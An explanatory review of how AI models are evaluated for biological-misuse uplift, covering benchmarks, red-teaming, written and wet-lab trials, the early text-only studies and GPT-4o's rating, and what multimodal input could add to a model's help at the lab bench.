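# Multimodal inputs and the limits of text-only testing in AI biosecurity evaluations

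## What do biosecurity evaluations of AI models measure?

Biosecurity evaluations of AI models test whether a model could help someone cause harm with biological materials. AI developers run them before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent research groups run their own. Most of them test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models answer requests in writing and increasingly accept photographs, video and speech as well as text.

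The concern is mainly that AI models could help people gain the skills to make biological weapons. Much of modern biology is dual-use, meaning that the techniques behind a vaccine or a gene therapy could also be used to make a pathogen. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, note that governments can restrict the fissile material needed for nuclear weapons, but biological threats start from things abundant in nature and need only common laboratory equipment, so the skill to carry out complex procedures is one of the main barriers that remain. A model that could coach a beginner through those procedures would weaken that barrier. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, raise a similar concern that models now do so well on biology tests that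 novices, people with little or no laboratory experience, might acquire dual-use skills through interactive help.

### Uplift over the internet

A model's correct answer is weak evidence of danger if the same answer is in a textbook or on YouTube. Evaluators therefore ask about uplift, which is how much better a person performs with a model than a similar person does without it but usually with internet access. Developers also use uplift to define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. Many publish these thresholds in safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework's threshold as "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon.

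*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting definitions of "uplift". RAND, an American research organisation, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) used the term only for harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next, without comparing human performance. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues consider "uplift study" a misnomer because some such studies find no gain. The measured effect can also be negative.

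McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, that search engines now include AI answers and that websites carry AI-written text. A comparison group with an ordinary browser may therefore be getting some AI help. Some evaluators restrict that group to roughly what was online in 2023, and Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries and chatbots on the network. A trial estimates what AI adds in total when the comparison group's internet is free of AI, but if the group uses today's internet, the trial estimates what one more model adds to what anyone can already find.

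The usual measures are simple to calculate but easy to mix up. In a hypothetical trial, 100 people attempt a task with only the internet and 10 succeed, while another 100 use both the internet and a model and 20 succeed. The success rate is *p*₀ = 0.10 without the model and *p*₁ = 0.20 with it.

- The difference is *p*₁ − *p*₀ = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.
- The risk ratio is *p*₁ / *p*₀ = 2. ("Risk" comes from medicine and means only the probability of the outcome, in this case success.)
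- The odds ratio compares successes to failures in each group: (20/80) / (10/90) = 2.25.

The risk ratio and the odds ratio are almost equal when success is rare, but they diverge when it is common. If 40 of 100 people succeeded without the model and 80 of 100 succeeded with it, the risk ratio would be 2, the difference would be 40 percentage points, and the odds ratio would be 6. Reading that odds ratio as "six times as likely to succeed" would overstate the effect threefold. The literature uses both ratios. Hong and colleagues, for instance, give risk ratios for finishing a task and odds ratios for how far participants got through its steps, so readers can't compare the two directly.

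Uplift ratios also have a ceiling, which has already caused confusion. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines a trial that Anthropic ran for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had set fivefold uplift as the mark of significant additional risk, against an internet-only baseline of 25%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible ratio from that baseline is 4, so no model could reach the threshold. The published description left open whether the scale ran higher. The two underlying rates are more useful to a reader than any single summary of them.

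### Four kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published a taxonomy of biological evaluations in December 2024 that separates tests of the model itself from tests of its effect on people. The first group includes benchmarks and red-teaming, and the second includes controlled trials on paper or in a laboratory. These methods become more realistic and more expensive roughly in the order listed.

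A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Evaluators put the questions to a model, count the correct answers, and often compare the score with that of human experts. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and their scores can be compared between models and over time, which is presumably why developers rely on them so heavily. By Ho and Berg's count, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations in mid-2025, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They range in difficulty from something close to a science quiz to the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard troubleshooting problems, many of them with images.

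Benchmarks leave out the user, who would have to think of the question, notice if the answer is wrong, and carry it out if it is right. Experts write the questions in technical vocabulary, while a novice at a lab bench may not know which details to mention. Ho and Berg seem right to conclude that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise treats benchmarks as at best a proxy for the risk.

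In expert red-teaming, specialists converse with the model, probe its safeguards and try to draw out harmful help, adapting each request to the last reply. They record what they obtained and judge how accurate and serious it was. Because they can adapt, they find things that a fixed list of questions would miss, but failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is unlikely, as the *International AI Safety Report* warns. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) argues that red-teaming can prove that a dangerous capability exists, but by itself gives no stable statistical basis for saying how much a population of non-experts would gain over a baseline. Expert red-teamers can also recognise a good answer on sight, which novices often can't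 do.

A written uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task on paper, such as answering questions or drafting a plan. Organisers give some participants a model and the others only the internet. In the biological part of one such trial, by Gupta and colleagues from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field. One group planned without the model, another planned with it from the outset, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. This design produces estimates of both "generative" uplift, for making a plan from scratch, and "revisionist" uplift, for improving an existing one. Experts who did not know which group a plan came from scored its accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success.

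The results show why evaluators look beyond the quality of a model's output. Plans made with the model were sometimes rated equivalent to an expert's instructions, yet Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain, not in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. The novices fell short on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, so a model's benchmark score can overstate what a beginner will get from it.

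In written trials, graders estimate whether a plan would work, but nobody carries it out. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift studies, and many were "highly dubious" about using paper tasks as a stand-in for a realistic threat.

A wet-lab uplift trial puts participants in a laboratory with physical biological materials. They attempt a proxy task, which is harmless but requires skills similar to those needed for a dangerous one. The organisers score the steps participants complete and what they produce, which is often measured with instruments. Such trials are slow and expensive. The largest public one, by Hong and colleagues, ran for eight weeks with 153 participants, and smaller trials give very uncertain estimates.

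Even laboratory trials do not test whether participants could obtain the room, equipment and materials, because the organisers supply them. Ho and Berg expect errors in both directions. A trial would exaggerate the danger if its proxy task were too easy or its laboratory too well stocked, but it would understate what a determined person might do if participants worked for only a few weeks and had little stake in the outcome. McCaslin and colleagues also describe a trade-off between following a whole pathway and studying one step of it closely.

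### What can be written down

Much of the disagreement over these tests is about what kind of knowledge laboratory work requires. In baking, for comparison, the recipe is written knowledge of quantities, temperatures and times. An experienced baker also knows that their oven runs hot and that dough needs less water in damp weather. This is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people rarely write down and usually learn from colleagues or by doing, though the baker could explain this part of it if asked. Bakers judge by sight whether dough has risen enough, and a photograph conveys this better than a description. Kneading is a physical skill for which no description can replace practice, and this kind of knowledge is called somatic tacit knowledge.

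As laboratory examples, Hong and colleagues mention sterile technique, which is largely a physical skill, and judging cells' health by eye, which is largely visual. Beginners have traditionally learned both from a mentor. The two kinds of skill overlap, since a person who handles equipment well is also watching what happens.

Sceptics of AI-driven biological risk put great weight on somatic tacit knowledge, or bodily skill, which neither multiple-choice questions nor written trials test. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", a rise in what an unskilled person can competently do in an actual laboratory. Ho and Berg agree that the tests leave out bodily skill but think the sceptics overstate the point at least somewhat. They argue that expert virologists do not rank bodily skill far above the other obstacles, and that not all tacit knowledge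 is somatic, so a high score on questions about unwritten know-how should still move a sceptic a little. Written tests miss little if a novice can learn most of the skill through words, but they miss more the more it depends on the eye and the hand. For the eye at least, it matters whether a model receives a picture or only the novice's description of it.

### Modality

A modality is a form in which information enters or leaves a model, such as text, still images, video or speech. A multimodal model accepts or produces more than one. Inputs and outputs need to be described separately because their modalities can differ. If an evaluator shows a model a photograph with a written question and receives a written answer, the input is image and text, and the output is only text. If a user points a phone camera at a bench, asks a question aloud and hears a reply, the input is video and speech, and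 the output is speech. The Frontier Model Forum lists modality, capability and outcome among the things that define what an evaluation is about.

People often confuse the types of input a model can accept, the types its product lets users send, and the types an evaluation used. A product may allow fewer types than the model accepts, as when an app for a model that accepts images has no upload button. It may also allow more, as when a voice app transcribes speech and sends the model only the text.

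A text-only test uses written questions and answers, even if the model can accept other inputs. Many tests of multimodal models are text-only. In the pilot trial that Romero-Severson and colleagues ran at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the volunteers who had a model typed their prompts at a terminal, so the results concern written help.

When participants choose what to send a model, evaluators can tell only from the logs whether they sent images. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants given models could upload photographs and had been trained on the models' vision tools, yet 40% of them never uploaded one. McCaslin and colleagues had anticipated a similar problem, that participants may not know they can send a picture of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. They recommend that evaluators report what training participants received and what extra tools they had, such as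 a live video feed from the workstation to the model.

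## Why did the early assessments use only text?

Three studies published between June 2023 and January 2024 set the pattern for testing whether chatbots could help someone prepare a biological attack. In each, people typed questions to a model and reported or wrote up what they learned, without handling any biological material. This format partly reflects the chatbots of 2023, which worked mostly in text, but that does not explain why OpenAI still used written tests to rate the biological risk of its model GPT-4o in August 2024, when the model already accepted images, speech and video.

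### The first written studies

The earliest assessment was a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes three groups of three or four non-scientists who spent an hour asking chatbots how a person might cause a pandemic. The groups used OpenAI's GPT-4 and several other chatbots, and could also search the web on their own devices. The chatbots named candidate viruses and pointed the groups to published laboratory protocols, but missed at least one important technical requirement.

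Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-capable agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as someone credibly identified such agents. Their exercise is too weak to support that conclusion. Every group used a chatbot, so there was no baseline for measuring uplift, and Soice and colleagues themselves describe the exercise as qualitative, without repeated prompts or detailed records. The groups also ran out of time before asking a chatbot to walk them through a protocol. Soice and colleagues thought there was little need, because the published instructions were already so detailed. This assumes that a beginner can do laboratory work from a good enough text, which sceptics who stress physical skill would reject.

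RAND's January 2024 study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), added a comparison group. Researchers worked in teams of three, or "cells", and each cell played attackers in one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed language models, which makes 12 cells in the main comparison. Each cell had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with at most 80 hours of work per member. The cells with a model used it through a custom chat interface.

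Four experts in biology and four in security then rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the ratings into a "viability" score, the geometric mean √(*b* × *o*), where *b* is biological feasibility and *o* is operational feasibility. A plan rated 3 on both scores 3, while a plan rated 5 and 1 scores about 2.2, although its ordinary average is also 3. They chose this measure because an attack needs both parts to work.

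The plans written with a model averaged 3.30 and the internet-only plans 3.52, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.64). Cells using one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only cells, and cells using the other scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few cells, the study could have detected only a difference of about one point, and Mouton and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would have taken ten times the sample. In the chat logs, one model refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web.

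A cell's membership seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. RAND ran three extra cells, all with a model, whose members had different backgrounds. Two, whose members had little experience of biology or language models, scored lowest and third-lowest of all 15 cells. The third, whose members were highly experienced with language models, scored highest. Its plan did not go through the formal discussion round, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, but Mouton and colleagues attributed the result mainly to the members' diligent reading of academic papers rather than to the model. A planning exercise favors people who read well, and it may not identify those who would do well in a laboratory.

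Mouton and colleagues limited their conclusion to planning. They expected laboratory work to bring further difficulties, and in a note they cited the computer scientist Andrew Ng's point that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial at the end of the same month. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone worked individually through five written tasks, one for each stage from the initial idea to release, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The experts assigned GPT-4 used a research version that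 did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version. Graders scored the answers without knowing whether a model had helped.

On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no speed advantage and little innovation in any group. None of the gains was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which needs no such correction. Whether the trial counts as a null result therefore depends on the choice of analysis, and OpenAI's own summary, "at most a mild uplift", is about the strongest conclusion the results support.

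The completeness score illustrates how hard it is to capture practical know-how on paper. OpenAI designed it to measure whether an answer included all the tacit information needed for the key steps. But participants could earn points only for what they wrote down, and those with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers. OpenAI acknowledged that people who search the internet don't always record every relevant detail they find, even when they think it important. Some of the gain may therefore reflect the length of the model's output rather than the user's understanding.

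OpenAI was somewhat more worried by its results than RAND was by its own. It suggested that its unrestricted model, larger sample, different scoring and shorter, individual tasks might explain the difference. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that both studies were too limited to be conclusive and were more useful for shaping later research. That seems fair, given that OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects.

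### Documented and inferred reasons

The best-documented reason for using text is the threat these researchers had in mind. OpenAI distinguished two ways general-purpose AI could affect biological threats: more people could gain access to existing knowledge, or someone could create something new. It tested access first, calling it the most immediate risk because the models' core strength at the time was "synthesizing existing language information". Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which OpenAI cited, makes a similar case. Language models learn from large amounts of text, including scientific documents and discussion forums, and the main worry was that they would make existing knowledge and capabilities accessible to more people. Mouton and colleagues likewise asked whether a model could close an attacker's knowledge gap.

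If attackers are held back by missing information, written questions are a reasonable way to test whether a model supplies it. OpenAI had some reason to doubt that they are. Its team found that dangerous information was already easier to find online than they had expected, yet bioterrorism remained rare. They concluded that the bottleneck was more likely to be access to a laboratory or expertise in fields such as microbiology. A test of access to information isn't suited to measuring either.

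One partly documented reason is that image input was not yet widely available. OpenAI released it broadly for GPT-4 in September 2023, according to the company's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards.) Soice and colleagues had published their exercise three months earlier, and RAND tested models from the summer of 2023. Timing is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's own trial, which was published four months after the image release. The trial used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 without tools such as web browsing or data analysis. OpenAI said it withheld the tools for security reasons but gave no reason for leaving out images. The team may have already designed the trial around a text model when image input arrived, but this is an inference.

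Ease of grading is another reason that is only partly documented. OpenAI divided the trial into separate, specific tasks so that specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific could write objective marking schemes with correct answers. One expert scored each response, another confirmed the score, and an automated grader checked it again. Questions about photographs can have answer keys too, so objective marking does not by itself rule out images. But existing test sets and grading software were built for text, and this probably made text the easy choice. When OpenAI later tested GPT-4o's speech, it converted existing written questions to audio to reuse its datasets and tools. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) automated the assessment of written laboratory protocols because expert graders were often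 expensive and slow. Software can compare a written protocol with a marking scheme far more easily than it can judge whether a person is handling a sample correctly.

Neither OpenAI nor RAND gave cost as a reason for choosing text, but both described it as a constraint. OpenAI needed a considerable budget for participants, software and security, even though the typical participant finished in about three hours. Mouton and colleagues wrote that larger experiments would take more time and money. The even higher cost of laboratory trials probably discouraged evaluators, though the early reports don't confirm it.

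OpenAI limited the number of participants in its trial partly because each would learn something about biological threats. It also built the five tasks around different agents and processes, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single weapon. The experts worked under supervision at a secure site, where staff confiscated their phones.

There is also a more basic safety argument for written tests, although OpenAI did not make it explicitly. Evaluators can ask about the dangerous task itself in writing, but in a laboratory they have to substitute a proxy task and then argue about how closely it resembles the real one.

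### GPT-4o and its "low" rating

When OpenAI released GPT-4 with image input in 2023, its testers tried some scientific images. The model misidentified several dangerous drugs from pictures of their chemical structure, though it occasionally recognised poisonous foods such as some toxic mushrooms. OpenAI concluded that the model was unreliable and that nobody should use it for high-risk tasks such as identifying dangerous compounds. These were individual examples, and naming a substance from a picture is very different from helping someone with laboratory work. Still, they suggest why evaluators might have thought images a minor concern at that point.

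That position was harder to defend by the following summer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, covers a model that accepts any combination of text, audio, images and video and processes them all with the same neural network. OpenAI tested it under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, which then covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI introduced the results as evaluations of GPT-4o's "text capabilities" and said it had also tested persuasion in audio. It rated the biological risk "low", meaning that the model did not improve people's ability to create biological threats enough to reach the "medium" threshold.

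That rating was based partly on a written uplift trial similar to the GPT-4 one. Experts and novices answered questions about the main stages of creating a biological threat, using the internet, GPT-4o or a research version that did not refuse. OpenAI showed the pass rates in a chart but gave no figures in the text. It also didn't make clear whether the people with a model could search the internet as well, as participants in the earlier trial could. If they couldn't, the comparison would measure how well GPT-4o replaces the internet rather than what it adds.

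OpenAI also ran automated tests, including a set of questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, on which GPT-4o scored 69% "consensus@10". This means that the model answers each question ten times and its most common answer is graded. If a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.6 each time, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the correct answer wins the vote about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. If the probability is 0.4, the correct answer wins only about 27% of the time. Voting therefore raises the score on questions that a model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong. The 69% is not the chance that a person who asks once will get a correct answer. OpenAI gave no human score for comparison.

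In a footnote to the same card, OpenAI wrote that most of the Preparedness evaluations focused on "text and vision capabilities", depending on the risk, and that it had indicated this throughout the card. But it mentions only text in its introduction to those evaluations and no images in its account of the biological tests. Most likely, the biological tests used only text and the footnote is loosely worded, but OpenAI's account doesn't confirm this.

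OpenAI did use images elsewhere in its testing. More than 100 outside red-teamers examined GPT-4o, with image input from the second of four phases and live video in the last. OpenAI reported that the model could sometimes interpret scientific images, including signs of contamination in bacterial growth, but often made mistakes with complex figures. A beginner in a laboratory might well want help spotting contamination, but OpenAI discussed this ability under the model's scientific uses, not in its assessment of biological risk. Readers of the card could not tell whether tests with photographs would have changed the rating.

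The rating also became outdated quickly, whatever the modality. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its reasoning model o3 to reach the high-risk level. At the end of that year, Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models already increased the risk and that flawed assessments might create a false sense of security. They fault evaluators for relying too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, not for neglecting hands-on skill, and they cite an ultranationalist in Norway who carried out complex chemical syntheses. If they are right, written tests come closer to measuring the danger than critics of text-only testing tend to assume.

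### How OpenAI and Los Alamos described the gap

OpenAI had acknowledged the limits of its written tests a month before it published the GPT-4o card. On 10 July 2024 it announced a study with the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory of how GPT-4o could assist people with physical laboratory tasks. OpenAI (2024) called its earlier written tasks "indicative" but said they did not fully capture the skills of bench work. Its example was mass spectrometry, a method of identifying substances by the masses of their molecules or fragments. Knowing that an experiment calls for it, or even writing out the steps, is much easier than performing it correctly with real samples.

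In its announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) was more explicit about modality. It said the earlier experiments had tested people on written tasks rather than bench work, and had limited the model's inputs and outputs to text, excluding vision and voice. It also said existing work had not assessed how multimodal models could make it easier for non-experts to create a biological threat.

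The announcement combined two omissions that evaluators can address separately. They can have people do lab work while typing questions to a model, or they can give a written test with questions about photographs. The Los Alamos pilot trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues used the first approach.

In July 2024 the partners planned to address both omissions at once by having participants carry out and troubleshoot proxy tasks such as growing cells. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* described the first experiment as helping engineered *E. coli* bacteria produce insulin. OpenAI promised to test both experts and novices, but Los Alamos mentioned only experts when describing the trial. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reported that the work was under way by late 2024, with people asking GPT-4o questions as they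 worked on standard experimental tasks.

OpenAI also said it expected vision and voice to matter because a user unfamiliar with the parts of a laboratory setup could show it to GPT-4o through a camera and ask about it, instead of describing the problem in writing.

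## What could images, video and speech add to a model's help?

OpenAI predicted in an announcement that users could learn faster by showing a camera their set-up and, later, whatever had gone wrong with it. It had no results yet to support this. The idea is plausible, but a camera helps with only some of the things needed for a model's advice to be useful at a lab bench.

### From noticing a problem to fixing it

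Suppose a student is doing paper chromatography, a common school experiment. They put a dot of black felt-tip ink near the bottom of a strip of filter paper and stand the strip in a jar of water. Normally, the water climbs the paper and carries the dyes in the ink at different speeds, spreading the dot into bands of colour. This student gets only a grey smudge, because the water was deep enough to cover the dot and washed most of the ink into the jar.

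Before a model can help, the student has to notice that something is wrong and convey it to the model. The model then has to diagnose the cause, and the student has to act on the advice, in this case by starting again with less water.

Text causes the most trouble when the student describes the problem. They will probably type something like "the colours didn't separate", which fits many causes. They leave out the water level because they don't know it matters, and if they did, they would hardly need the model. The other steps work well without images, since the student can easily notice the problem and "use less water" needs no illustration.

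Beginners may also lack the vocabulary to describe what they see. A student looking at onion skin under a microscope may report "round cells with thick black walls" when the circles are air bubbles trapped under the glass. This honest description is misleading because it suggests a question about cells, when the fault is in how the student prepared the slide. Experience doesn't always solve this problem. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on laboratory and field research. One of them, who tests robots in deserts and on volcanoes, got no useful help from ChatGPT with a mechanical fault because "I can't really explain how the robot moves".

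A medical trial gives a rough idea of how much gets lost in a text conversation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of a patient and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. When the researchers gave the full description directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When participants consulted the models, the models mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Participants who consulted the models included one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time, worse than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home.

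Participants lost about a quarter of the correct answers when describing the case to the model, and about half of the rest between the model's reply and their own answer. The second loss arose partly because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. Better descriptions alone would therefore not have been enough. The trial probably understates how hard it is to describe a problem at a lab bench, because the participants were reading symptoms that doctors had already put into words.

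Users can also supply missing details later in a text conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 opened with only partial information, but in 7 of those the user added more later, sometimes because the model asked. A model that asked the chromatography student whether the dot was above the water would solve the problem in one exchange. A photograph should therefore be compared with a good text conversation, including the model's questions, rather than with a single badly worded message.

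### Photographs of a result

Researchers already show each other pictures when they need advice, even specialists, who can describe what they see better than a student can. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, one of the virologists behind the Virology Capabilities Test recalls that getting advice during a PhD meant showing colleagues pictures of cells or gels along with pages of the lab notebook.

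A photograph of the student's jar shows the water level even if the student doesn't think it is relevant, and a photograph of the microscope slide shows the bubbles whatever the student calls them. The student no longer has to pick out and describe the important detail, as they would when typing "the dot was under water", but they depend on the model to interpret the scene correctly.

A photograph adds nothing if it doesn't show the cause of the fault. The student might photograph only the dried strip, after emptying the jar, or the bottle might contain the wrong liquid, which looks just like water. A photograph also adds nothing if the user could already have named the fault, and very little if one follow-up question would have revealed it.

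### Live video

A photograph helps only after the user has noticed a problem and decided to ask. Live video could help earlier, by warning the student as they lower the strip into too much water. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) describes the purpose of monitoring someone through a procedure, such as cooking, assembling furniture or following a laboratory protocol, as alerting them to mistakes while they can still correct them. A biochemist interviewed by Hou and colleagues described a labmate leaving an incubator door open, which a camera in the room could have caught. The mistake ended the experiment and set the work back by weeks.

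Developers have begun to build assistants of this kind. *LabOS* (Cong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents its system, also called LabOS, as a "co-scientist" that sees what the researcher sees. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton have worn the system's glasses in early pilot tests, according to Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*. The glasses stream video to software that compares it with the written protocol, talks the wearer through each step and flags lapses in technique.

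Video can't help with a mistake the camera can't see, such as a wrong calculation the day before, and a warning is of little use once a mistake can't be undone. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVIA*, want an assistant to notice a mistake before the next step begins. They add that it should then judge later steps against what the person actually did, since a mistake changes the state of the work and the original plan may no longer apply.

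The warnings also have to depend on the video, because an assistant that does no better than a timer adds nothing. Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, found that a timer that raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step, with no access to the video, outscored every published system at flagging mistakes on one benchmark. The scoring allows 15 seconds' leeway either side of a mistake, and annotated mistakes tend to fall at the ends of steps, so a timer's alarms can be close enough to count by chance. Chen then trained a small model that did respond to the video, so this is a fault in some current systems and tests, not a permanent limit.

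Chen cites earlier research showing that false or repeated alerts make people less likely to act on the next one. Eight of the 12 people interviewed by Hou and colleagues leaned towards an assistant that stays in the background until asked, and one said that being told aloud about a missed step "would drive me nuts". Several wanted the assistant to interrupt when a serious mistake was imminent.

A shared view has drawbacks even when a human expert is watching. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes simulated emergencies in which ambulance crews wore camera glasses so that a remote doctor could see the patient. The 15 teams analysed had fewer communication breakdowns than with a radio, but their calls took longer than phone calls. Missed views affected coordination, and shared visual attention averaged only 55.6%. A head-mounted camera points where the wearer's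 head does, and a beginner may well be looking at the wrong thing.

### Speech when the hands are busy

Speech mostly changes when people can ask questions. A neuroscientist interviewed by Hou and colleagues builds tiny implants from wire thinner than a human hair. Questions occur to him just when he has the wire in position and can't let go, and he wanted to ask them without walking to a computer. Another participant, who studies primates, already uses ChatGPT's voice mode when building equipment in the field, for questions such as which blade will cut acrylic. Speech does little for the student who can't describe the problem, because anyone who doesn't know the word for something can't say it aloud either.

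Speech could lead beginners to ask more questions. In a teaching laboratory, a student measuring coloured water with a pipette might ask which line to read while still holding the pipette up to the light. If they had to put it down and type, they would probably guess. Spoken answers could also be easier to follow because they arrive during the action.

Speech is only a convenience if the student can stop and type without losing anything. It adds nothing where people can't bring in a device. One laboratory in the study by Hou and colleagues bans phones, laptops and paper notebooks to prevent contamination, and a neuroscientist keeps electronics out of the experiment room because their signals might disturb his recordings. Spoken answers are also hard to refer back to. Two participants wanted audio with a screen that kept the current step or diagram in view, and three worried that sound would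 distract them or affect the experiment.

### Generated demonstrations

A model can also send images and video to the user, which would mainly help the user act on its advice. It could draw the student's own jar with the water line below the dot, or show a hand holding the pipette at the right angle. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey of AI systems that work from first-person video, describes a prototype assistant called Vinci that watches a live stream, converses by voice and can generate step-by-step demonstrations. Vinci's existence is not evidence that people learn more from its demonstrations than from written steps, and sending images and video to the user is the least tested of the four uses.

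If a good diagram or video of a task is already online, a generated one adds nothing unless it shows something the existing one can't, such as the user's own equipment. Errors also seem most likely in these user-specific details. In an early stage of the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues found that a multimodal version of ChatGPT often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Those volunteers could notice that the button was missing, but a realistic video of someone pressing it might persuade a beginner to keep looking for it.

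### An illustrative model

A simple model can combine these effects. Once the user has noticed a problem, let

*P* = *c* × *d* × *a*

where *c* is the chance that the user conveys the problem, *d* is the chance that the model then diagnoses it correctly, and *a* is the chance that the user then carries out the advice successfully. The numbers below are invented to show how the factors interact and are not estimates from any study.

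| Situation | Conveyed (*c*) | Diagnosed (*d*) | Carried out (*a*) | Success (*P*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed description | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Photograph, read well | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Photograph, read poorly | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Typed description, difficult manual task | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.028 |
| Photograph read well, difficult manual task | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.056 |

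A photograph that doubles the chance of conveying the problem doubles the chance of success, from 0.14 to 0.28. But if the model interprets images so poorly that its chance of a correct diagnosis halves, the gain disappears. A photograph helps only if it raises the product *c* × *d*, so its benefit depends on how much less accurate the model is when working from an image instead of a written description.

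The model has no term for whether the student notices a problem, which is where live video would help. If the student notices only half of their problems, every figure in the last column halves, and a good monitoring system could recover some of that loss. The model also treats failed advice as harmless, although wrong advice can ruin materials or waste weeks. And *P* includes problems the student might have solved with a web search, so it isn't a measure of uplift.

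It also describes only one request, and people can usually ask again. With three independent tries at the same problem, a success rate of 0.14 rises to 0.36 and a rate of 0.28 rises to 0.63, so the photograph's advantage shrinks from twofold to about 1.7-fold. Real tries aren't independent, though, because a student who doesn't know that the water level matters may leave it out every time. The advantage grows if a long experiment goes wrong in several places. If the student must solve three separate problems with one try at each, the chance of finishing is about 0.3% with typed descriptions and 2.2% with photographs, an eightfold difference. A modest gain per request could therefore matter more in long procedures than in the short tasks that are easiest to test.

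### Do skill and facilities limit what any modality can add?

A beginner with a result worth photographing has already set up an experiment and completed most of it, and asking a good question about the result takes some expertise. This is a reason to doubt that images, video and speech would add much. SecureBio accepts this argument "to some degree" but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a person to the point where they get stuck. That seems right for well-documented tasks, but it also implies that much of the help comes before anyone takes a photograph, and that text can provide a lot of it.

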